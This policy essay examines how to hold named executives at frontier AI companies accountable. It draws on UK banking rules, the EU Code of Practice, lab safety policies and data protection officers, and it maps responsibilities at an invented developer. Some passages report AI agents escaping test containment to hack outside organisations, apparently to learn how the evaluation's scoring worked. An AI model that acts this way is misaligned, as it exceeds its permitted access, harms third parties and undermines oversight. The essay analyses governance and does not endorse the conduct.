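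Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy took that approach in the AI Agent Accountability Act, announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that their agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place. Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to block developers and operators.

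The words "had reason to know" would stop a developer from benefiting from its own ignorance. In the example, the developer was testing the model's hacking skills, so it could hardly deny knowing about them, and the case would depend on the developer's safeguards.

It is less clear whether the chief technology officer could go to prison. Murphy said that the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time", but the liability that MeriTalk describes falls on developers and operators, with no separate offence for officers. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley spoke of making corporations liable for recklessly designed agents when he outlined the plan. If "developer" means the company, an executive would be at risk mainly under the ordinary rules on people who take part in a crime. Murphy's claim is therefore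 plausible only if the bill's definitions cover individuals, or prosecutors can show that an executive personally took part.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke or evaded the bans could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). These penalties are for building something forbidden, so they do little to settle how to judge a manager who does lawful work badly.

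Darryl Slabe, a researcher on AI liability and former lawyer, proposes a new crime that only companies can commit. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) models it on a UK offence under which a large organisation is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had reasonable prevention procedures. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a set threshold and that the defendant developed and deployed it, with internal use counting as deployment. The company would then have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken reasonable precautions.

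The law could instead treat an AI as an employee, so that its acts count as the company's. Slabe objects that this would make the quality of the safeguards irrelevant to guilt, and that courts would still have to find a criminal state of mind somewhere. Under the offence he proposes, the trial would examine the safeguards. In the example, the company would have to explain to a jury why nobody acted on the engineer's report.

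Slabe would reverse the burden of proof, much as Parliament did for bankers in 2013 before abandoning the rule. The reversal is easier to justify when the defendant is a company, which holds the documents and cannot go to prison. He also accepts that such offences rarely produce convictions, but hopes they will change industry practice anyway. This is a weak point, because it has been hard to show that rarely used penalties change behaviour under the UK financial regime.

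### The case for holding only the company liable

Martin Petrin, a professor of corporate law, thinks the law is moving away from personal fault altogether. In *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin 2026), he argues that courts usually hold a company responsible by finding a person who did wrong and attributing that wrong to the company. As AI systems act with less human involvement, the immediate cause of harm may no longer be any one person's act, and this method then fails. Petrin would instead ask whether the enterprise as a whole met an objective standard of care.

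Some American courts have combined the acts or knowledge of several employees to establish a company's fault. Courts in AI cases tend to examine how an organisation designed, controlled and supervised its system. Petrin thinks existing law can handle most of these cases, because the harm usually results from a corporate failure in design, testing or supervision. He expects that managers' personal fault will eventually play only a marginal role.

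This is a serious objection to individual accountability. In the example, the leak involved an engineer, whoever wrote the vague summary, and an executive who did not ask about it. Penalizing only the executive could leave in place the reporting system that failed her.

Petrin still expects managers to ensure that the company has appropriate systems, processes and controls, which is close to what the SMCR requires of a senior manager. His argument is stronger against punishing an executive for a model's individual action than against requiring her to run containment competently. People also still make many of the most dangerous choices at an AI company, such as whether to start a test despite a reported leak or to release a model.

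The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes making frontier AI developers liable for catastrophic harm however careful they had been. Under its model state bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted autonomously. Catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue, and every frontier AI developer that contributed to the model could be liable for the whole loss, with a right to recover shares from the others.

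Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove what went wrong inside a secretive company. It also gives developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. Petrin doubts that strict liability suits AI in general, because the risks vary so much between uses, but he allows for narrower versions. The Institute's bill is narrower in that it covers only the largest harms. The payroll break-in would fall far short of the bill's threshold, unless a court decided that the break-in had significantly disrupted critical infrastructure.

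The bill may also make individuals liable. Its definition of a developer includes any person who controls one through day-to-day managerial authority over developing or releasing models, but excludes passive investors and board members without such authority. A founder who controls the company and directs its research could therefore be personally liable for billions of dollars without being at fault, which is harsher than anything in the SMCR.

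Other company-only proposals are milder. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The congressional panel also discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents.

Company liability is the better way to compensate victims, but it gives the company less incentive to prevent harm when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, because the company cannot lose more than that. Personal sanctions are most useful in that situation, and they make more sense as a supplement to company liability than as a replacement.

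### Which body would enforce it

An authority that judges AI executives needs to understand the technology and know how to build a fair case against a person, and few bodies can do both. The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models but does not regulate the companies that make them. The FCA has run cases against individuals for years but does not specialise in AI. The most practical arrangement in Britain would probably be for the Institute to investigate the technical facts and for a regulator with experience of cases against individuals to decide on sanctions, subject to appeal to a tribunal.

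American proposals mostly give federal departments powers over companies and models. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could restrict development that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

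The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, order a dangerous system slowed or shut down, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Anthropic has been lobbying for a draft bill under which the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to halt a release, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports. As these outlets describe them, neither proposal would give the enforcing agency a list of answerable executives. Such a list would help an official who needs to know at once whom to call about an escaped model.

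State attorneys general are already acting. California has subpoenaed OpenAI to find out how far a developer is responsible for what its agents do, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. But prosecutors usually act after something has gone wrong, whereas a supervisor could have asked the chief technology officer about the leak before the test. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will receive filings from large AI developers, has more experience with this kind of continuous supervision, though of banks and insurers.

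The authority must also decide whether managers need its approval before they start. The UK and Ireland require approval for the most senior financial posts. Australia requires firms to register their named managers, and Hong Kong requires only notification for most of its Managers-in-Charge. Approval can keep out someone with a record of misleading regulators. It also requires the authority to decide what qualifies a person to run a frontier AI company, when hardly anyone has done the job and most of those who have are still in it.

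A new AI authority would have to approve or reject those incumbents on its first day. Rejecting a founder could mean removing the person who controls the company, and approving everyone would make the check worthless. Registration, with a power to object and to remove people later for cause, avoids this problem and still gives the authority its list of managers. It would let some unsuitable people in, as the UK's approval system did with Paul Flowers.

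### Reaching executives in another country

UK financial regulators can hold some executives abroad to account because the UK firm needs permission to operate. An executive at a foreign parent company may need approval as a senior manager if they significantly influence how the UK firm is run. If the executive refuses to cooperate, the regulator can put pressure on the firm.

An AI developer in California can serve British customers over the internet without this kind of permission. If it has a London office, the head of that office might have no say over training or release, and naming that person would create the fall guy that Linklaters warned about. Linklaters also noted that regulators often cannot enforce their fines in other countries. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for failing to answer a request for information, after 4chan's lawyer had already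 said it would not pay.

Criminal charges do not solve the problem of enforcing British rules against managers in the US, because the UK-US treaty generally allows extradition only if the conduct is punishable by at least a year in prison in both countries. Failing to answer a British regulator's questions may well not be a crime in the US, and the same would be true of a new British offence of running an AI company carelessly.

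The UK could instead make access to its market conditional on the developer naming an executive with real authority over its models, who would agree in writing to answer to the British regulator. Banning that executive could then be effective, because the company would have to replace them in the role or stop selling in the UK. A developer might withhold its models from Britain rather than agree, and a smaller country would find it harder to insist on these terms.

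American states face a similar difficulty. Florida's attorney general has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, according to Dickinson Wright. US courts generally look at each defendant's own connection with the state, so running a company that has customers in Florida may not be enough to bring a Californian executive before a Florida court. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply wherever people could access the model or suffered the harm, but a state statute cannot override that constitutional limit. California is much better placed because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

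Britain has the same advantage over Google DeepMind, whose headquarters are in London. A UK authority could question and sanction its leaders with ordinary domestic powers, but would have little power over the heads of DeepMind's Californian rivals. The rules would give Google a reason to move its most important decisions to California unless they also applied to foreign developers as a condition of selling in Britain.

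## Deciding who is named and for what

An individual accountability regime for AI needs a list of responsibilities that somebody must answer for, whichever authority runs it. The UK's financial rules are an example of how to write one. The EU has published a voluntary code that divides up responsibility inside AI developers, and some developers have created relevant posts and committees themselves.

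### How UK banks allocate responsibility

The regulators write the list of prescribed responsibilities, and each bank decides which senior manager holds each one. The PRA's rules contain 30 and the FCA's add two more, according to the PRA's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026). This guidance has applied to banks since 24 April 2026. No bank has to allocate all of the responsibilities. The smallest banks have nine, and some responsibilities apply only to banks that trade with their own money.

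The FCA's *SYSC 24 Senior managers and certification regime*, a chapter of its rulebook, lists responsibilities in short entries. One covers how a firm guards against "the risk that the firm might be used to further financial crime". The manager who holds it answers for the firm's defences, so she is not liable merely because a money launderer gets past good ones. An entry on the misuse of AI models could take the same form. The PRA's list, as it stood in 2019, also included responsibility for allocating all the other responsibilities. That entry is worth copying because it gives one person a reason to make sure the responsibilities are divided sensibly.

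Each manager's statement of responsibilities covers their prescribed responsibilities, any business areas they run, and large temporary projects, such as replacing an IT system or fixing a problem a regulator has found. The PRA suggests up to 300 words for each item and warns that much shorter entries will probably be too thin, except at small firms. It also objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions.

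The responsibilities map has no set format, but it must include reporting lines, the decisions the board keeps for itself, the firm's place in any larger group, and the reasons for sharing any responsibility. If the documents are wrong, the PRA can look past them to find out who actually ran the activity.

Any fixed list of responsibilities will miss some, so the FCA's *SYSC 26 Senior managers and certification regime* requires banks and other large firms to have a senior manager with overall responsibility for each activity, business area and management function at all times. Anything a firm forgot to allocate would fall to the chief executive, but the FCA wants firms to allocate responsibilities deliberately rather than rely on this default.

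The person with overall responsibility is generally the most senior one managing the area under the chief executive and the board, and must brief the board about it directly. If a head of sales reports to a director who reports to the board, the director has overall responsibility for sales. At an AI developer, this test would often rule out the safety lead, who heads its work on severe risks. If the safety lead reports to a head of research who briefs the board, the company would have to name the head of research or have the safety lead report directly to the board.

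### What the EU and the developers have written

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains the nearest existing equivalent for AI. Developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act by following the Code, or they can show compliance in another way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The European Commission's powers to enforce those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The Code's chapter on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is for developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies.

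Developers that sign the Code commit to defining who manages severe risks at every level of the company. The Code describes one arrangement that counts as meeting the commitment:

- A board committee or another independent body oversees the company's handling of severe risks.
- The executives who run research and product development own the risks that their work creates.
- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development.
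- Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

The company's management bodies must also see that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Making the head of research responsible for the risks of research is the best idea in this part of the Code. The safety lead does not start the training runs, so a company that held the safety lead responsible instead could train recklessly and then blame the person whose warnings it had ignored.

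However, the Code deals with roles. Signatories describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate those roles, but the commitment does not make any individual answerable to the Commission for performing a role badly.

Anthropic has had a named post since the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Under the version of this safety policy in force since July 2026, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy, and receives staff reports of possible breaches.

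The officer and the chief executive jointly approve the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models create much of the risk anyway, the report must also be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

This is closer to a statement of responsibilities than anything in the Code, because one member of staff holds the post and its duties are public. But Anthropic chose those duties and can change them, and the officer does not answer to a public authority.

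OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigns responsibility mainly to groups. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, "OpenAI Leadership" approves or rejects them, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, which covers safety across all of OpenAI. An outsider can therefore tell who leads the oversight more easily than who makes the decision, since "OpenAI Leadership" could mean one person or a dozen.

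OpenAI has since published a second document explaining how it meets Californian and EU rules, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

### Eight responsibilities at an invented company

Suppose that the developer in the payroll break-in is called Larkmoor. It trains one family of models on computers that it rents from a cloud company, and it pays outside specialists to test them. Its founder is the chief executive, and an independent director chairs the board. Larkmoor might allocate its responsibilities like this:

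| Responsibility | Named manager | Decisions covered | Evidence kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Safety lead | What the framework requires; whether a model has crossed one of its danger thresholds | Each version and the reasons for changes; judgements on thresholds, including dissent |
| Large training runs | Head of research | Whether to start, continue or pause a run | Forecast of the model's abilities; safety lead's written opinion; test results during training |
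| Internal use of unreleased models | Chief technology officer | Which staff and AI agents may use a model, for what, and with what permissions | Register of uses and permissions; monitoring records |
| Release | Chief executive | Whether, when and to whom to release a model; whether to restrict or withdraw it | Test results; reasons for accepting the risk; unresolved objections |
| Containment during tests | Chief technology officer | Whether a test environment is safe to use; when to stop a test | Approval of each environment; reported faults and the response to each |
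| Model-weight security | Head of security | Who can reach the weights; where to store copies | Access logs; results of trial break-ins; exceptions and who granted them |
| Incident reporting | Chief operating officer | Whether to report an event, to whom and by when | Timeline from the moment any employee knew; reports sent; reasons for not reporting |
| Staff concerns | An independent director | How to investigate a concern; when to take it to the board | Confidential register of concerns, outcomes and the later treatment of those who raised them |

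The chief technology officer's statement for containment might read:

> The named manager is responsible for keeping models under test away from systems the models have no permission to use. This covers approving each test environment, acting on any reported fault in it, monitoring tests as they run, and stopping them. It includes tests that outside specialists run for the company. The safety lead decides which abilities to test.

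Under this statement, the chief technology officer could not have argued after the payroll break-in that the leak was somebody else's responsibility. Whether she had done enough about it would depend on the reasonable steps test.

She is also responsible for internal use, because it can be hard to tell where testing a model ends and using it begins. A model might solve practice programming problems in the morning and write Larkmoor's own software in the afternoon. If testing and internal use had separate owners, each could claim that a failure happened on the other's side.

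Larkmoor's chief operating officer is a better choice for incident reporting than its top lawyer, because she runs none of the activities most likely to cause an incident. The lawyer knows the deadlines, but the lawyer's job is to protect the company, and the confidentiality of legal advice might keep the reasons for a late report from the authority. British practice gives little guidance on this choice, because the FCA lets firms put their legal department under someone who is not a senior manager.

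The independent director is responsible for staff concerns because many of them will be about executives. The FCA normally expects a non-executive director to be a firm's whistleblowers' champion, and Anthropic sends reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer's conduct to at least one board member. Larkmoor's director would be accountable for investigating concerns properly, even if the employee turned out to be wrong about the danger.

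Eight entries will not cover everything. Suppose a government ministry asks Larkmoor to adapt a model and hand it over to run on the ministry's own computers. The request involves both release and weight security, but neither of the managers responsible for those areas has a statement that clearly covers the model after the handover. Under a UK-style rule on gaps, Larkmoor would have to make someone responsible, and the chief executive would be answerable until it did.

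### Chief executive or specialist

Naming the chief executive for all eight would be simple and would make the most powerful person responsible. But she could not follow all of them closely, and the FCA warns firms against giving one manager more than they can handle. The authority would also learn nothing about who runs what. If Larkmoor named only specialists, the chief executive could set impossible deadlines and let them take the blame.

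The UK names the specialists and keeps the chief executive responsible for managing their performance. This works for most of Larkmoor's list, provided the specialists have enough power to do their jobs. The chief executive herself should still be responsible for release, because someone has to weigh the danger against revenue and pressure from competitors, and nobody below her can settle that.

A chief executive without technical knowledge might simply sign whatever she was given, so Larkmoor should keep the test results and unresolved objections with her decision. OpenAI already promises something similar at company level. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* commits it to documenting why a model's severe risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might make that reasoning fail.

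The rules could also bar one person from holding certain roles together. In the UK, the same person cannot be both chair and chief executive of a bank, and a large bank's chief risk officer must be independent. An AI regime could similarly prevent one person from being responsible for both release decisions and the safety framework. Otherwise a founder could set the threshold for what is too dangerous and then decide that her own model fell below it.

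Independent directors also need a reason to challenge a founder. In the PRA's example, a chair who has serious concerns about an overly dominant chief executive could face disciplinary action if the chair knows that nobody has addressed or recorded those concerns, or discussed them with the board or the regulators.

When a developer belongs to a larger group, executives at the parent company may make the most important decisions. The PRA's rules for parent companies cover people who are directly responsible for decisions about the UK bank, but leave out those who only set strategy for the whole group. Under a similar rule for AI, a parent company executive who could order a model's release would be named. A group finance director who set the developer's annual budget probably would not be, although the budget can strongly affect how carefully the developer tests its models.

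### One owner or several

The two UK regulators differ on how managers can share responsibilities. The PRA lets a bank give a prescribed responsibility to two managers, but each then answers for all of it. The bank cannot divide the responsibility, though it can divide the job of running operations and technology. The FCA normally discourages joint responsibility, except in cases such as job shares and handovers. It accepts that large, complex firms may sometimes divide a responsibility, usually between no more than two people, if this leaves no gaps.

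The PRA's approach gives both managers a reason to watch the whole area, but it can seem unfair if one had little to do with what went wrong. The PRA partly deals with this by judging each person's conduct in light of what they concentrated on. Dividing the responsibility is fairer to individuals but depends on a clear boundary between their areas.

Larkmoor should have one owner for each item where it can. If it had one head of research for the main training run and another for the further training that turns the result into a product, the PRA's approach would suit it better. A dangerous ability may come from both stages, and work moves between them, so a boundary between the two roles could become inaccurate within months.

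Firms also have to update the map when they reorganise. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a news article. The duties may have gone to capable people, but an outsider would need a map to identify them.

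UK banks must update the allocation of responsibilities internally as soon as practicable, but they have six months to tell the regulator. That would be too long for a company that might train and release a model in that time. An AI rule could require the new holder to accept each responsibility in writing before the old team closes.

### Decisions or risks

Larkmoor's list consists mostly of activities, each with the decisions that go with it. Listing the decisions makes it fairly easy to check who decided to start a training run and what they had read beforehand. But a list of decisions alone would miss failures that nobody decided on. No one at Larkmoor chose to leave a route to the internet open, but an engineer reported it and no one acted. The containment entry therefore covers acting on reported faults as well as approving environments.

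A list of decisions can also be easy to evade. If "large training run" meant only a single run above a certain amount of computation, the head of research could split the work into smaller runs, or make a finished model much more dangerous with further training that used little computation. The entry should cover any training, whatever its size, that the company expects to take a model across a threshold in its safety framework.

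The alternative is to name one manager for each risk. OpenAI sorts severe risks into cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. A manager for cyberattacks would have a strong reason to look for weak points anywhere. But other people would make the decisions about training, release, testing and security, so she could fairly say that she controlled none of them.

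Allocating by activity is better for this reason, though it can still leave a risk that no manager is responsible for. To guard against this, the safety lead could list, for each catastrophic risk, the safeguards Larkmoor relies on and the manager responsible for each. If a safeguard has no responsible manager, the safety lead should raise this with the chief executive and the board. This gives the safety lead a substantive role in the map without making them answer for everyone else's work.

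### Cloud companies and outside testers

Larkmoor cannot put another company's employees on its map, but its models run on that company's machines. Under the UK approach, the firm's own managers remain responsible for monitoring the supplier. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm's executives may have to answer for an operational failure that follows management's failure to monitor an outside supplier.

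Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write in *Catastrophic Liability* that under nuclear law, operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to put adequate security in place. They argue that AI companies should likewise stay responsible for harm from their systems, even when other people misuse them.

The analogy is strong for theft of model weights, since keeping thieves out is the developer's job. It is weaker inside the cloud company's data centre, where Larkmoor does not hire the staff or control who enters. Larkmoor's head of security can answer for choosing the provider, encrypting the weights, limiting who holds the keys, and checking that the provider does what it promised. To make anyone answer for the data centre, the law would have to place a duty on the cloud company and require it to name its own manager. Each company's map could then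 list the other's contact.

Outside testers are useful only if they are independent. The chief technology officer needs to be able to refuse a test environment that could leak, but she could also use that power to block a test that might embarrass the company. Larkmoor could require her to give written safety reasons for any refusal, and it could let the safety lead appeal to the board.

The contract with the testers should specify who controls the network connection, who can stop a test, and how quickly each side must tell the other about a fault. A named manager who signed a contract without these terms would struggle to show that she took the risk seriously.

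### Testing the map on three incidents

The first test is the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents in a cyber evaluation had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. If OpenAI had used Larkmoor's map, its chief technology officer would have been accountable for containment.

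METR thought the agents' main motive was to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. If their training had taught them to pursue a high score by almost any means, the head of research might also have been partly to blame. The PRA can consider sanctions against any or all of the managers whose areas were involved, and an AI authority would need the same freedom. The map does not determine how to divide blame between the person who trained a reckless agent and the person who failed to contain it.

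Detection is another weak point. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The European Commission's Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but that period starts only when they know or reasonably suspect that their model was involved, so a developer could investigate slowly without missing the deadline. Larkmoor's containment entry covers monitoring tests as they run, so its chief technology officer would have to explain why an outsider noticed the attack first.

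The second case is the delay in notifying Australia about an incident involving a portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. At Larkmoor, the chief operating officer would answer for a late notice. She could say that nobody had told her, so the evidence in the table includes a timeline that starts when any employee first knew. If the testing team had kept the problem to itself for weeks, the chief technology officer would answer for that part of the delay.

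It is less clear who had to receive the notice. California's and New York's laws require developers to report to those states, and the Code covers reports to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. A manager who thought incident reporting meant only meeting those deadlines could meet them all and still not tell the Australian government. Larkmoor should write into her statement that she must also tell the people and governments affected, wherever they are.

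Responsibility is hardest to allocate in Anthropic's case. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported that month. Larkmoor's chief technology officer would again be responsible, unless outside testers had set up the environment. In that case, she would be responsible for approving their arrangements, but only the contract would determine who had to notice the mistake.

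Anthropic's policy leaves uncertain whether the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for setting up test environments. The officer is responsible for implementing the policy, but Anthropic's non-exhaustive list of the officer's duties does not include this task.

Tests of dangerous abilities also complicate the EU Code's separation between the executives who own risks and the one who monitors them. At many companies the safety team would naturally run these tests, so the people who check everyone else's risks would also be creating one. Under Larkmoor's map, the safety lead chooses the tests and the chief technology officer must approve the test environment. This approval delays each evaluation, and a safety lead in a hurry to test a new model may be the person who most wants to skip it.

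## Independent officers required by law: data protection and chief AI officers

Larkmoor's map names the executives who make the dangerous decisions. A law could instead require the company to employ someone who advises on those decisions without making them, checks how the company carries them out, and talks to the regulator. European data protection law has required such officers since 2018. US federal agencies have chief AI officers, but their duties are quite different.

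### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal data. Article 37 requires a data protection officer in public bodies other than courts, and in organisations whose core activities involve either regular and systematic monitoring of people on a large scale or large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health or criminal records. A hospital needs an officer, for example, but a joinery firm that only keeps a payroll does not unless national law requires one.

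Suppose a hospital wants to send patient records to an AI company. Under Article 39 of the GDPR, its data protection officer tells managers what the law requires, monitors whether they comply, advises on the risk assessment if they ask, and is the regulator's point of contact. She can tell the chief executive in writing that the plan is unlawful, but she cannot stop it.

Under Article 38, the hospital must involve her early, give her resources and access to the data, and let her report directly to its top management. It may not instruct her on how to do her tasks, or dismiss or penalise her for doing them.

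If the hospital goes ahead and the plan turns out to be illegal, the hospital is liable. The GDPR places the duty to comply on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, and the officer does not decide that. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities confirms that officers are not personally responsible for their organisation's breaches. Personal liability would also make the officer a worse adviser by giving her a reason to object to everything. A company that obstructs its officer, or fails to appoint one when it must, risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

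### Dismissal and conflicts of interest

Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, saying it was outsourcing the work. The GDPR bans dismissing an officer for doing the job, which does not obviously cover outsourcing, but German law allows dismissal only for good cause. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in 2022 that EU countries may give officers this stronger protection, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz*. However, the protection cannot prevent the dismissal of an officer who is no longer qualified or does not do the job.

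Breaking the GDPR's basic protection against dismissal can cost an employer little. Chambers' *Three months protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* describes a Brussels case in which the employer failed to prove that it had dismissed its data protection officer for reasons unrelated to the role, and the court awarded three months' salary. That sum would be trivial for an AI developer with billions in revenue, so a law that copied Article 38 for AI would need a stronger safeguard, such as requiring the company to give the authority reasons before removing the officer.

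Another part of Article 38 allows an officer to have other duties, provided they do not create a conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the officer also chaired the works council, which represents employees, and the company removed him because it thought the two posts conflicted. The CJEU held that a conflict exists if an officer's other duties involve determining the purposes and methods of handling personal data. National courts must apply this test case by case. Germany's Federal Labour Court decided later in 2023 that chairing a works council is normally incompatible with the officer's role, since the council decides which employee data to request and how to use it.

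In *Two hats, many clashes*, the law firm Matheson cites an officer who is also chief operating officer or chief technology officer as a common example of a conflict of interest, and notes that Irish and multinational businesses regularly combine the posts. A conflict exists if one job involves checking decisions made in the other, and nobody has to show that the person gave bad advice.

The UK nearly abandoned this design. The last Conservative government's data protection bill would have replaced data protection officers with a "senior responsible individual" from the organisation's senior management, who would have had to delegate any task that created a conflict of interest. The bill did not pass before the 2024 election, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 kept data protection officers.

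### How officers rate their own independence

In 2023, 25 data protection authorities jointly investigated how organisations appoint and treat their data protection officers. Most of the officers who took part felt they had the necessary skills, had clear tasks and could act independently, according to A&O Shearman's *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, called the results encouraging. But the EDPB's *Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) also lists obstacles, including too few resources, conflicts of interest and too little contact with top management.

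Like the surveys of UK financial firms, this evidence is self-reported, and officers have some reason to tell a regulator that they work independently. The results still suggest that a legal guarantee of independence can have some effect inside ordinary companies. But how independent officers feel does not show whether their advice changes what those companies do, which is harder to establish.

### Chief AI officers in US agencies

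*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), a memo from the White House budget office, required every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days. The officer was primarily responsible for managing the risks of the agency's own use of AI. Certain uses automatically counted as affecting people's safety or rights, and only the chief AI officer could decide that a particular use did not. To do so, the officer needed a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to the budget office within 30 days.

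*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) replaced that memo in April 2025. Chief AI officers still oversee compliance but must also promote the use of AI. A White House fact sheet, which MeriTalk quotes, calls them "change agents and AI advocates".

The new memo focuses on high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, such as who receives a benefit or whom the police treat as a suspect. Agencies must test such systems before using them, assess their impact, monitor them, and give the people affected a way to appeal. An agency that does not meet these requirements must stop using the system.

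The chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this power, and must report each waiver to the budget office and review it every year. The officer can also revoke a waiver, or overrule a colleague who has decided that a system is not high-impact. The agency must then meet the requirements or switch the system off. Chief AI officers can therefore indirectly stop the use of a system, a power that data protection officers lack.

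However, chief AI officers would fail the *X-FAB* test if it applied to them, because they promote AI, monitor whether the agency respects the safeguards and grant exceptions to them. For an independent check, the memo instead requires someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system to review its impact assessment. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments and sign.

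AI developers have most reason to copy this part, because the person who signs cannot later claim that nobody raised the problem. But the reviewer has no protection from dismissal, and under the memo, officials at the "lowest appropriate level" should accept the risk. The UK's financial regime instead places responsibility on senior managers. A developer that followed the American approach could have a team leader sign for a model that the chief executive wanted released.

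### What the first audit found

In *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), Wang, Suzgun and colleagues looked for chief AI officers at 266 agencies in October 2024. They found public appointments at only 80, though these included 33 of the 35 largest. Of the 80 officers, 71 (89%) already held another post, most often chief information officer. Only the Justice Department had appointed someone from outside government.

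In anonymous interviews with some of the officers, those at larger agencies saw advantages in a full-time role, since requests from Congress, oversight bodies and journalists could take up much of their time. Others thought a small agency did not have enough AI work to fill the job. One interviewee felt the officers' council had too little knowledge of AI.

About a third of agencies requested specific funding for AI in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, which asked for $435 million, these agencies requested an average of $270,000 to support the officers' work, enough for perhaps one or two staff.

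The study relies mainly on public documents, so it shows whether agencies filled the post but gives little evidence of whether the officers prevented harm. It also predates the 2025 memo. Rea (2026) reports in *Checking In on the CAIOs*, a post on an events company's blog, that all major agencies have a publicly named officer and that most others have someone doing the work, sometimes on top of other duties. MeriTalk reports that an official from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has argued that the officers need more of "a seat at the table".

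Holding several posts is a serious problem for an officer whose job is to monitor. For example, a chief information officer who is also chief AI officer may have to check whether an AI system she bought meets the safeguards. Holding several posts matters less for an officer whose job is to coordinate, which is how most agencies seem to have treated the chief AI officer role.

### Lord Holmes's AI officer

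In the UK, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond introduced the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* in November 2023. It would have required any business that develops, deploys or uses AI to designate an AI officer, and larger companies to describe the officer's activities in their annual reports. The bill fell at the 2024 election (Computing, *Artificial Intelligence regulation bill introduced in House of Lords*). Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025, but it had not got past its first reading by July 2026 (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*). Holmes (2026) was still calling for legislation in February 2026.

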